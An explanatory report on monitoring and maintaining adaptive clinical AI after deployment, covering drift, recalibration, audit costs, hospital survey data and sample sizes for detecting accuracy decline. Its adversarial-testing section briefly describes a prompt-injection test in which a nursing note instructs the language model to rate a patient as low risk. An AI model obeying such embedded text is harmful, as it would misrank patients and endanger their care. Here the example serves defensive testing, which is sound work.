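# Keeping adaptive AI safe after deployment when resources are limited and errors are costly

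## What adaptive AI is and what keeping it reliable involves

Adaptive AI systems are machine-learning systems whose behaviour changes after they enter use, either because they keep learning from new data or because someone updates them. Hospitals use them to identify patients who are getting worse, banks to screen payments for fraud, and transport operators to steer or supervise vehicles. A system that passes its tests at installation can still fail later if its surroundings change, an update goes wrong or somebody attacks it. Keeping it reliable takes work for as long as it stays in use, and many organisations that depend on such systems are short of the staff, data or money for this work.

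A hypothetical 300-bed hospital buys a model that scores inpatients for their risk of deterioration, meaning transfer to intensive care or death within the next 24 hours. The company that sells the model and later updates it is the *vendor*, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the *deployer*. Every four hours, the software calculates each patient's probability of deterioration from their age, vital signs and latest laboratory results. If the probability is 0.10 or higher, a nurse from the rapid response team goes to the bedside. Before switching the model on, the hospital runs it on last year's records and is satisfied because about 20 in 100 of the patients who scored about 0.20 did deteriorate.

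In the eighth month the laboratory replaces the machine that measures lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The new machine reads a little higher on the same blood, so scores rise across the hospital and nurses check on patients who are no sicker than before. In the fourteenth month the vendor installs version 2, which is more accurate on average across the vendor's customers. It adds a component that processes nurses' written notes with a general-purpose language model rented from another company. The hospital gets a page of release notes. In the twentieth month the wards begin giving antibiotics and fluids within an hour when they suspect infection. The model still returns 0.20 for patients whose readings used to mean a one-in-five chance of deterioration, although their chance is now closer to one in eight.

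### Four ways for a model to change, or to stay the same

Until version 2 arrived, the hospital had a *locked model*, one whose parameters (the numbers, set during training, that turn a patient's data into a score) stay fixed until someone deliberately replaces them. The FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, adds in its glossary of AI terms that a locked model gives the same output every time it receives the same input. If the vendor had refitted the model each January on the latest records, the hospital would have had a *periodically retrained* model, which is locked between updates. A model that *learns continuously* changes its parameters as new cases arrive, following a process defined in advance, without anyone deciding on each change separately. In a draft specification on risk in medical devices, the international standards body ISO similarly distinguishes models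 that need retraining after a period of use from models that learn continuously from patient data.

In version 2, the vendor replaced the underlying model but kept the product's name and screen, an arrangement that fits none of these descriptions well. The company behind the language model can also replace it with a newer one. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators work together, has a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) that lists lost performance after a change in a third-party model among the risks manufacturers should address.

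The effect of such a swap is hard to judge from outside. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, cites a test in which researchers gave the language model GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, some months apart, and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. Language models often vary their answers from one run to the next anyway, so part of that figure may have nothing to do with any update, and a deployer who sees only the answers cannot easily tell how much.

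*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketed medical AI is generally locked once a regulator has authorised it, and that each later change needs controlled validation. In medicine, then, the continuously learning model that people tend to imagine when they hear "adaptive" is the exception, although the FDA's glossary reserves the term "adaptive model" for it. For safety, it is more useful to define an *adaptive AI system* as any system whose behaviour changes after deployment, through either continuous learning or successive updates. By that definition, the invented hospital's series of locked models is an adaptive system.

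### How a locked model gets worse

The model's scores became less accurate in the eighth month and again in the twentieth, although nobody had changed the model. The new lactate machine caused *data drift*, a change over time in the inputs a system receives. *Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. The new infection treatment caused it, because the same vital signs and laboratory values now go with a lower risk.

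If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, data drift is a change in P(X), how often each combination of inputs occurs, and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), how likely the outcome is for a given combination. A risk model estimates P(Y | X) from past records, so when P(Y | X) changes, the estimate becomes wrong even if P(X) stays the same. When only P(X) changes, the harm is less certain. The estimate for any given combination is as accurate as before, but more patients may now have combinations that were rare in the vendor's training data, where the estimate was already poor.

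Real events usually change both the distribution of the inputs and what those inputs mean. The lactate machine did both, since a patient with a recorded value of 2.3 today would have had a recorded value of 2.0 last year.

A locked model used by the US Veterans Health Administration shows this kind of decline on a large scale. The model scores more than five million veterans in primary care on their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) kept the model's coefficients at their original values and recalculated the scores for each year. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which corresponds to roughly 18,000 additional false alarms.

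Judging from the paper's figures, the decline looks more like concept drift than data drift. In both years, the model caught about 48% of the veterans who had the outcome. But the outcome fell from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, so a group of the same size, the tenth with the highest predicted risk, contained fewer of them. The average predicted risk stayed at 3.7% even though the outcome had become rarer. Kolla and colleagues name shifted inputs, such as outpatient visits and laboratory values, as contributors, but the decline was no smaller when they refitted the model without those inputs.

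It is also not obvious in advance which changes will do harm. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict death in hospital on records from seven Toronto hospitals, then checked whether known events showed up as shifts in the data. Two of the hospitals had moved to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, a change much like the invented lactate machine. The researchers detected no shift there. They did detect one at another hospital, where the number of BNP and D-dimer tests changed (doctors order these for suspected heart failure and blood clots). Unlike the delivery of a new machine, a change in what doctors order may come with no notice. The changes in BNP and D-dimer testing reduced the model's accuracy for several groups of patients. For those with respiratory disease, its AUROC fell by 0.12.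 The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Performance does not always decline after deployment. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Most of the fall came with the 2019 scores. When the researchers measured the outcomes for those scores in March 2020, 15.7% of the flagged veterans had the outcome, and the share dropped further to 14.3% a year later. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a model much like the invented one in live hospital use, and its performance held steady through an informal follow-up of about eight months. Although that follow-up was short and informal, a deployer cannot assume that a model has decayed merely because it is old, so someone has to check its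 performance.

### Monitoring, correcting, attacking, testing again

*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs, surroundings or opponents change. To sustain it, a deployer or vendor has to repeatedly monitor the system, retrain it and run adversarial tests for as long as it is in use.

*Monitoring* means repeatedly checking a deployed system's inputs, outputs, accuracy and effects. An input check compares recent data with data from a reference period and raises an alarm when a chosen measure δ of the distance between the two distributions exceeds a threshold ε. Guan and colleagues write this rule as δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε. A weekly input check on lactate values would probably have detected the new machine within the month. It could easily have missed the new treatment, because patients arrive with much the same values as before. Afdideh and colleagues say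 that the drift score in *AEGIS*, their software for this kind of oversight, registers only changes in the inputs.

The hospital needs *labels*, the correct answers for individual cases, to see concept drift directly. It learns these later or gets them from an expert. It can then compare accuracy this quarter with accuracy at validation and raise an alarm when the gap exceeds a set margin. Labels for a 24-hour outcome arrive quickly. Guan and colleagues point out that in many other uses, a clinician has to annotate each X-ray by hand, or the outcome takes a long time to appear.

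Labels that arrive quickly can also mislead. Suppose the nurse visits and treats a patient with a high score, and the patient recovers. The record now shows a high score and no deterioration, as it would after a false alarm. A model that learned continuously from such records would lower the scores of the patients whom the visits help. IMDRF asks manufacturers of continuously learning models to remove such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible.

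Checking an AI system's effects involves more than measuring the model's performance. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed studies of clinical AI after development and found problems that accuracy measures miss, such as staff relying too heavily on the output or lacking time for the extra work. They also found monitoring more useful where it led to a defined corrective step. This finding is tentative because few of the studies observed systems in live use, but monitoring seems unlikely to help patients if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

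The lightest correction is *recalibration*, which adjusts a model's scores or its decision threshold without refitting the whole model. A common form leaves the model alone and passes its output p through a formula with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

After the change in infection treatment, about 12 in 100 patients who score 0.20 deteriorate. Setting b = 1 and a = −0.6 changes a score of 0.20 to 0.12 and a score of 0.10 to 0.06, without changing how patients are ranked.

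Recalibration is often enough. Guan and colleagues describe seven models of acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients about as well as before over nine years, while their predicted probabilities became less accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. In a subsequent trial run at 12 sites, the data differed enough that the decision threshold needed recalibration, although the system had not yet influenced any patient's care.

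Recalibration of this kind cannot correct a wrong ranking. If early antibiotics help patients with infections but not patients who are bleeding, an infected patient and a bleeding patient who both score 0.20 no longer face the same risk. No single formula applied to the score can separate them. That calls for *retraining*, which means fitting the model again on newer data. Retraining needs many reliable labels and in effect produces a new model with its own errors.

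*Adversarial testing* means deliberately trying to make a system fail, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. For version 1, the testers might delete a blood pressure or enter lactate in the wrong unit, and see whether the software still returns a confident score. Version 2 takes in free text, so from the fourteenth month they would also need to test what happens when a nursing note contains a sentence telling the language model to rate the patient as low risk.

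Each of these steps leads to *revalidation*, which means testing a changed system, or an unchanged system in changed conditions, before relying on it again. This makes the work a cycle. Suppose the hospital deals with the lactate machine by subtracting a constant from each reading before the model receives it. It has to test the correction on fresh cases and reset the reference period for its input check. Then version 2 arrives, which the vendor has trained largely on data from hospitals with the newer machines. The correction, which was harmless with version 1, now makes every patient look slightly healthier than they are. The hospital must discover this, remove the correction, set a new threshold for version 2 and repeat the adversarial tests. When the treatment of infection changes six months later, it has to revalidate the system again.

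During any of this, the hospital may need a *fallback*, the procedure that takes over when the system is unavailable, distrusted or withdrawn. Here it is the paper chart nurses used to add up warning signs before the software was introduced, and it works only if they still know how to fill it in. In a real case reported by Guan and colleagues, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis-alerting model in April 2020 after a change in its patients caused spurious alerts.

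### High stakes and four kinds of scarcity

The same cycle applies to software that recommends films, where a month of bad recommendations does little harm. A setting is *high-stakes* when an error can do harm that is severe, irreversible, or able to spread faster than anyone can stop it. A missed deterioration is severe and often irreversible. Version 2 could also spread harm quickly, because the vendor can install it on every customer's wards overnight, along with any flaw it has. The hospital has to find a fault before enough patients have died for it to show up in the death count, whereas the film company can also learn what to fix from its failures.

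The hospital has little money for monitoring software and hours of testing, the prices of which are covered in the next section. It also lacks skilled staff. Only one analyst understands the model, and she also produces the hospital's monthly returns. Labelled cases are scarce too. Perhaps twenty patients deteriorate in a month, so if the model flags sixteen of them in March and thirteen in April, the drop could be due to decay in the model or to chance.

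The invented hospital also lacks *access to the vendor's model*. The vendor holds the parameters and the training data, so the hospital can adjust its own alert threshold but cannot retrain the model, and it may not learn what changed between versions. IMDRF advises manufacturers who build on someone else's model to check its version history, how often it changes and what support the supplier promises, and to consider how gaps in that information affect safety. The hospital needs the same information but, as a user of the finished product, has less leverage to get it.

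More money would ease some of the other shortages more than others. A hospital could hire a second analyst, if one is available, and pay clinicians to review old charts and supply labels. But the number of patients who deteriorate limits how precise the statistics can be, and more funding would not increase that number. A vendor that treats its parameters as a trade secret is also unlikely to disclose them at any price a single 300-bed hospital could offer.

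## What the work costs and who can pay for it

In the invented hospital, the fix for the new lactate machine was to subtract a constant from each reading, which takes one line of code. Most of the cost is in the work before and after that change. Somebody has to connect an input check to the laboratory's records and repair the connection when the laboratory changes its software. When the alarm goes off, the analyst has to find out whether the patients have changed or only the measurements. A clinician has to agree that the correction is safe, and somebody has to confirm the outcomes of the test cases. The analyst also has to record the correction so that whoever installs version 2 knows to undo it.

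The table divides the work into eight parts. The last column gives the main driver of each cost, which matters later for small organisations.

| Part of the cost | What the deployer pays for | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | Linking inputs, scores and outcomes, and repairing the links | Number of models and source systems |
| Labelling | Establishing the correct answer for enough cases | Number of models and the precision wanted |
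| Expert review | Clinicians' judgement on whether a change matters for care | Number of models |
| Computing | Running the model and the checks on it | Number of cases |
| Investigation of alarms | Tracing each alarm to its cause | Number of models, and how often their surroundings change |
| Repair | Recalibration, retraining and revalidation | Number of faults and updates |
| Documentation | Records of versions, tests and decisions | Number of models and updates |
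| Vendor fees | Licences, hosting and support | Contract terms, often the number of users or cases |

Most of the cost is people's time. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite an earlier review of hospital decision-support software that found labour was the largest category of implementation cost. Computing can still be an obstacle. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a comparison at Yale that took a supercomputer several days to run. It covered six systems that predict deterioration, as the invented hospital's model does.

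### Hours, the value of time, and cash

Wang and Wang distinguish three easily confused things: the work people can be observed doing, the value of the time it takes, and the cash an organisation spends. If the analyst spends 20 hours on the lactate alarm, the observed work is 20 hours. If her time is worth $50 an hour, the value of that time is $1,000. The hospital spends no extra cash, because her salary stays the same, but it still loses something because her monthly returns are now late.

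Software that saves staff time does not necessarily save money. If it saves a nurse ten minutes per shift, the hospital's budget does not change unless the hospital pays for less overtime, employs fewer people or treats more patients.

Wang and Wang examined 12 deployments of AI in hospital documentation, scheduling and other operations. They found evidence in all 12 of work that staff did after installation. Only one deployment had a value for staff time, and only two had any information on cash costs, which was incomplete in both. Wang and Wang selected deployments that reported such work, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common it is elsewhere.

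The extra work does not always cancel the benefit. One of the 12 was a year-long controlled study in a German eye department, where senior doctors kept checking documents that colleagues had written with AI. The change in the amount of revision did not differ significantly from that in the comparison group, and documentation became more efficient.

Formal economic studies have similar gaps. Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 117 economic evaluations, most of which reported that the AI saved money or was cost-effective. Only 28% of the evaluations included the cost of implementing the tool, and 57% included the cost of operating it. Part of the reason is that in 63% of the studies the tool was at an early stage of development, so nobody had yet paid to keep it running. But a hospital can learn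 little about its own future costs from such a study's finding that a tool is cost-effective.

### A running cost from Taiwan

The only deployment with a dollar value for staff time was in Taiwan. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the record system of three hospitals. The language model drafts nurses' handover notes for the next shift, and a nurse checks, edits and confirms each draft. The researchers estimated that this saved a total of 474 to 981 hours a month across the hospitals. At $10 an hour for nurses' time, they valued the saving at $4,740 to $9,810 a month, compared with operating costs of $1,871 to $2,464.

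The measured time runs from the nurse's first click to her final confirmation, so it includes checking the draft. That matters because nurses edited 51% to 86% of drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. However, the baseline is weak because it covers only September 2024, the month before the change. There was also no comparison group.

The estimate of time saved may also be too low. Chen and colleagues multiplied the minutes saved by the number of inpatients, about 22,000 a month. But nurses wrote a separate note for each patient on each shift, about 107,000 notes in October. Their statistical model estimates an average saving of 63 seconds per note, which would total nearly 1,900 hours a month at that volume.

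The cost figure is much narrower than the saving because it covers charges for using the language model but not the staff who designed the prompts, connected the record systems and dealt with faults. In testing, for example, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was nowhere in the patient's record. The team tightened the instructions, decided that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and went back to displaying vital signs directly, but nobody has published what that work cost.

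The charges for the model rose by almost a third between October and December, while the number of notes rose by about 4%.

### What an audit took at Stanford

The best figure for what it takes to check a model comes from a Stanford audit of two models that predict a patient's risk of dying within about a year (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022, *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*). Doctors wanted to use the models to choose which patients to talk to about their wishes for end-of-life care. One model came from Epic, a vendor of electronic health records, and Stanford had built the other. The team tested both models on hospital medicine and cancer wards, and the Epic model alone in primary care.

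Waiting to see which patients died would have taken at least a year, so the researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years for primary care). They counted a "no" as a positive label. The audit therefore measured agreement with clinicians' expectations, which are a rough stand-in for mortality.

Auditing two models took 145 hours in primary care, 111 in hospital medicine and 88 in oncology, or 344 in all. KFF Health News reports that the audit took 115 hours, but that is the average per setting.

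In primary care, clinicians needed about 6 hours to answer the question about their patients and 3 more to record the answers. Sending them the requests took 25 hours, and organising chocolates as a reward took another 26. The team spent 25 hours calculating how many patients it needed, 41 on data processing and analysis, and 9 on getting ethics approval to link patients to their clinicians. The remaining time went to extracting the scores, presenting the results and surveying the people who would decide whether to use the model. Oncology took less time, partly because two oncologists on the research team labelled their own patients.

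The audit gave the doctors results they could act on. In hospital medicine, the Epic model at the team's chosen threshold flagged 20% of the patients whose death would not have surprised their doctors, while the Stanford model flagged 69%.

A smaller hospital might need longer. Stanford already held its patient records in a common research format and had a daily feed of who was in hospital, and the team had help available from an employee with permission to extract Epic's scores. The 115 hours do not include any repair, and Lu and colleagues did not put a price on the time.

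A second audit should be quicker. About 40 of the 115 hours went to rewriting code and presentations, so the team estimated that a repeat would take 75 hours per setting.

### Ten models, four times a year

A hospital may have many models to check. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, American hospitals with any AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16 in 2025. Uses and models may not match one to one, but ten models is a reasonable number for an illustration.

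If the ten models work in pairs in five settings, and each audit covers both models in a setting, quarterly audits at Stanford's rate of 115 hours each take 5 × 4 × 115 = 2,300 hours a year. That is more than one full-time employee works in a year, which is about 1,920 hours at the 160 hours a month that Chen and colleagues assume. The total depends heavily on how many models can share an audit and how much code the team can reuse.

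| Arrangement | At 115 hours per audit | At 75 hours per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Two models share each setting | 2,300 hours (1.2 posts) | 1,500 hours (0.8 posts) |
| Each model has its own setting | 4,600 hours (2.4 posts) | 3,000 hours (1.6 posts) |

The bottom row assumes that auditing one model in a setting costs as much as auditing two. That is plausible because the most expensive of Stanford's three audits, in primary care, covered only one model.

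Few hospitals would need a full audit of every model each quarter, and automatic checks can do part of the work between audits. Time is also a constraint. Stanford's audits took eight to ten months from start to finish, largely because people had other work and clinicians took time to reply. At that pace, a hospital would still be working on one quarterly audit when the next two were due to start.

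### What American hospitals report doing

According to the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology, 66% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% did in 2024. The definition of predictive AI is broad and includes older statistical risk scores as well as machine learning. The figures are based on usable answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024, with response rates of 58% and 51%. Analysts weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that replied and those that did not.

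The table gives the 2024 results by type of hospital. The last two columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and count those that checked *all or most* of their models.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Checked accuracy | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 53% |
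| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 62% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Uses another records vendor | 50% | 52% | 49% |

Published figures from this survey differ because some include only hospitals that checked all or most of their predictive models, while others also include those that checked some or few. In 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive models said they checked "all" or "most" for accuracy and 17% said "some" or "few", for a total of 80%. For bias, the shares were 44% and 29%, for a total of 73%. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The study behind those figures almost certainly used the stricter count, since the bias figure matches the "all or most" share exactly and the accuracy figure is only two points lower.

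Overall, 79% of hospitals monitored their models after installation. The figures for independent hospitals (38%) and members of systems (62%) must be for a different measure, because no average of them can reach 79%. They are consistent with the 58% of all hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. The association first asked about monitoring in 2024, so a published chart description that dates these results to 2023 must be mistaken.

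All of this is self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, and a hospital that looks briefly at a model once a year can say that it monitors the model. Another 18% of hospitals did not know whether they monitored their models. The remaining 3% or so said they monitored none.

### Why a small hospital pays more per patient

It is tempting to read the table as proof that small hospitals cannot afford the work. The argument behind that reading has several steps:

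1. Most of the cost of checking a model arises once per model, however many patients the model scores.
2. A small organisation does not need proportionately fewer models than a large one.
3. A small organisation cannot share the cost with others.
4. It therefore pays more per patient, and will either check its models less or go without them.

Labelling is a good test of whether costs really arise once per model, because one might expect a smaller hospital to need fewer labels. Lu and colleagues calculated how many labelled patients they needed to compare the expected number of deaths with the number the model predicted. They wanted a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1.34 around a perfect ratio of 1. If φ is the share of patients with a positive label, their figures fit the formula

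n = 44 × (1 − φ) / φ.

The required sample was 176 patients in primary care, where φ was 20%, 66 in hospital medicine, where it was 40%, and 19 in oncology, where it was 70%. The formula doesn't include hospital size, so a hospital with 25 beds needs as many labels as one with 1,000 and will take longer to collect them.

A hospital that audits one model each quarter at the 75-hour rate spends 300 hours a year on audits. That is 1.2 minutes of staff time per admission if it has 15,000 admissions a year, roughly what the invented hospital might have, and 18 minutes if it has 1,000. Some costs are lower at a smaller hospital, because language model charges depend largely on use and fewer patients means fewer individual alerts to look into, but these were not the main costs at Stanford.

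There is less evidence about how many models small organisations need. The average of 9.4 uses is not specific to small hospitals, and a rural hospital without a cancer ward has no use for a cancer model. It is also unclear whether the cost of checking explains the low rate of use among independent hospitals. They may have older records software, or doubt that the models help.

In the survey, hospitals differ more by whether they belong to a system than by size. For monitoring, the gap between system members and independent hospitals is 24 percentage points, and the gap between the largest and smallest hospitals is 12. For accuracy, the gaps are 35 and 9 points. The accuracy gap between system members and independent hospitals also widened between 2023 and 2024, as system members rose from 66% to 76% and independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%. If the main problem is having nobody to share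 the cost with, a 60-bed hospital in a large system is better placed than an independent hospital several times its size.

These comparisons do not adjust for one another, so the apparent effect of belonging to a system may partly reflect size, wealth or records software. A bigger problem is that the question let hospitals count a check on data "from your hospital or health system", so a small member could answer yes because colleagues had tested the model on patients at the system's main hospital. Sharing tests this way is supposed to save money, but it does not show that the model works on the small hospital's own patients.

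For-profit hospitals' answers may have come from head office. In 2023, exactly 85% of these hospitals reported checking all or most models for accuracy, and the same share reported checking for bias. In 2024, both figures were 83%. A few chains answering for all their hospitals would produce this pattern.

Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, also list unequal capacity for governance as one of four gaps in American oversight of hospital AI. They drew on 22 studies and an analysis of regulations, but did not estimate how much the inequality costs.

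### When checking pays for itself

Checking costs money, but it can also prevent losses. At UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, clinicians use software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Wang and Wang report that the accuracy of the diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template. Staff who were monitoring the software noticed the drop, redesigned the template and trained the clinicians who used it. Without monitoring, the errors might have continued for months.

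At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm prompted oncologists to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients at high risk of dying. During the pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, KFF Health News reports, and a routine check revealed the decline. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the algorithm, said that by then it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, and that this may have led some patients to have unnecessary chemotherapy.

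Both cases are good evidence that monitoring can catch serious faults, but neither account compares the cost of monitoring with the value of what it prevented, so they provide little evidence about whether it is worth the cost. In addition, the fault at UW Health was in documentation, and Wang and Wang warn against expecting a fault of that size in other tools.

Small hospitals remain at a disadvantage even when prevented losses are counted, because those losses also depend on the number of patients. At the same 300 hours a year, the larger hospital breaks even if monitoring prevents harm worth 1.2 minutes of staff time per admission, while the smaller one needs 18 minutes' worth. Monitoring could therefore be justified in the larger hospital but not in the smaller one, even if both use the same model with the same fault.

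If the fault can kill patients, 18 minutes per admission may still be worth spending. But the small hospital has to find somebody who can spare two months a year.

### Nobody's job

Larger hospitals often have the same problem. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports on interviews with 21 people who work on medical AI, 19 of them in the United States. About half were clinical informaticists, who manage medical data and software, and the rest were clinicians, computer scientists and experts in law or ethics. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, but the researchers found no structured, well-funded plan for maintaining them, even at large university hospitals that were building their own models.

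Their phrase "responsibility vacuum" describes work that people agree is necessary but nobody has been assigned. The interviewees tended to explain why somebody else should do it. One machine-learning researcher did not think that making sure deployment went well was part of a researcher's role. Interviewees described hospital IT departments, which seemed the natural choice, as too busy keeping existing systems running. Doctors and nurses use the output every day, but they see one patient at a time, and a nurse who notices an odd score may never hear that a colleague noticed another one last year.

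One computer scientist worked in an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice that the data were implausible. That system was ordinary software rather than AI, and a wrong laboratory value is easier to recognise than a risk score of 0.20 that should have been 0.12.

Owens and colleagues go further and suggest that some institutions benefit from not knowing, because they may escape liability for harms they never detected. The interviews support this claim less well than they support the existence of the vacuum. Interviewees mostly described fear of being left behind by competitors as the motive, and the point about liability relies on earlier sociological work. The study also cannot show how common any of this is, because it had 21 interviewees, recruited partly through personal contacts.

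The national survey is consistent with this but does not prove it. In 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI named more than one group as accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Only 41% included IT staff. Several groups may well evaluate the AI better than one if each knows its part. But the division of labour is probably unclear in the 18% of hospitals where the respondent did not know whether anybody monitored the models.

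A shortage of money only partly explains why no one is responsible for monitoring a hospital's models. One interviewee thought hospitals would have to create a new, well-paid position, and another described training junior engineers who left for better salaries as soon as they were good at the work. But a university hospital that can afford to develop its own models can presumably afford to pay someone to monitor them. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told a panel that he did not believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Stanford's audit suggests that he was exaggerating, but it does not suggest that many health systems can do this.

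Research on monitoring practice also suggests that monitoring depends more on people than on tools. Wang and Wang cite a review of 25 frameworks for managing clinical AI, which covered planning more often than later stages. They also describe two accounts of hospitals that organised monitoring, one for four predictive models and one for 17 radiology algorithms. Those hospitals paired a technical owner with an operational one, ran scheduled checks and decided in advance who would be told about a problem. At UW Health, too, a dashboard could display the fall to 35%, but people with the time and authority had to change the template.

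One interviewee proposed borrowing a rule from American medical laboratories, which must each appoint a director responsible for the quality of their tests. In one respect, a small hospital could do this more easily than a large one, because having fewer departments leaves less room for confusion about who is responsible. In the invented hospital, the obvious candidate is the analyst. She would need protected hours and the authority to switch the model off. She would also need a deputy who understands the model, because if she leaves, nobody else there knows why the software subtracts a constant from every lactate reading.

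## Detecting a decline when there are few cases

Even if the invented hospital gives its analyst protected hours and the authority to switch the model off, she still has to decide what to measure. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that divides monitoring into three parts. *System integrity* means the software runs without errors and changes to other IT systems have not disturbed it. *Performance* means it stays accurate as medical practice and the incoming data change. *Impact* means clinicians and patients still benefit from it. A monitoring plan states which measures to use, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do.

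In practice, these parts come down to five kinds of check.

| Check | Needs labels? | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime and errors | No | The laboratory link breaks and scores stop arriving | Scores arrive on time but are wrong |
| Inputs | No | A new lactate machine reads higher | A new treatment lowers the risk of patients with the same readings |
| Outputs | No | Twice as many patients score above 0.10 | Scores stay the same while the outcome becomes rarer |
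| Accuracy | Yes | The model gives low scores to patients who deteriorate | It fails in a small group while the average holds up |
| Effects on people | Yes, and usually a comparison group | Nurses ignore the alerts | A harm too small to separate from other changes on the wards |

The first three checks are easy to run because they need no labels, but their alarms are hard to interpret. For example, two periods might each have 5,000 patients, whose ages have a standard deviation of 18 years. If the average age differs by nine months between the periods, the difference will be significant at the 5% level in a standard test, but such a small change is unlikely to make the model noticeably worse.

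One remedy is to raise an alarm only when the shift is large. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which addresses small and medium-sized companies working on medical AI, gives the example of an alarm when the population stability index exceeds 0.25. To calculate the index, the analyst sorts patients into bands and adds up (q − p) × ln(q / p) across the bands, where p is a band's share of patients in the reference period and q is its share now. Suppose the shares of patients with low, medium and high lactate readings were 70%, 20% and 10%, and are now 50%, 30% and 20%. The share with high readings has doubled, but the index is only 0.18, so there is no alarm.

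Comparing distributions also does little to catch a single bad record. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual shifts from isolated abnormal inputs, such as an extreme laboratory value, which can immediately cause a confident but wrong prediction. The software needs a separate check on each record as it arrives.

Guan and colleagues describe monitoring a model's outputs by tracking how often it predicts each result and how confident it is. This approach can miss a decline, as with the veterans' model, whose average predicted risk stayed the same while the outcome became rarer.

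Checking accuracy against labels is more direct, but the result depends on the measure. For the veterans' model, *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags) hardly changed, so a test of sensitivity alone would have missed the increase in false alarms.

Effects on people are the hardest to measure, partly because the nurses' visits prevent some of the deteriorations that the model predicts. Keyes and colleagues also list the effort and cost of monitoring among the obstacles for health systems with limited resources.

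### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model flags 90% of the patients who deteriorate, and its sensitivity then falls to 80%. The hospital wants a test that will probably detect this fall but will rarely raise an alarm if sensitivity is still 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm when the fall is real. The test is one-sided, because the hospital is looking only for a decline. The number of deteriorating patients it needs is approximately

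n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The values z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. This gives

n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 69.

All 69 must be patients who deteriorated, whether or not the model flagged them. If 2% of scored patients deteriorate, the hospital has to score about 69 / 0.02 = 3,450 patients and learn what happened to each. That takes nine weeks at a hospital that scores 20,000 patients a year and 2.3 years at one that scores 1,500.

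The waiting time depends heavily on the size of the fall.

| Fall in sensitivity | Cases needed | Patients to score | At 20,000 a year | At 1,500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 1,000 | Under 3 weeks | 8 months |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 9 weeks | 2.3 years |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 12,650 | 33 weeks | 8.4 years |

These figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it has only an estimate from an equally large sample of earlier patients, it needs 157 cases from each period. The smaller hospital would take more than five years to collect the 157 cases needed after the change. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, that sensitivity stays constant during the test, and that the hospital looks at the result only once.

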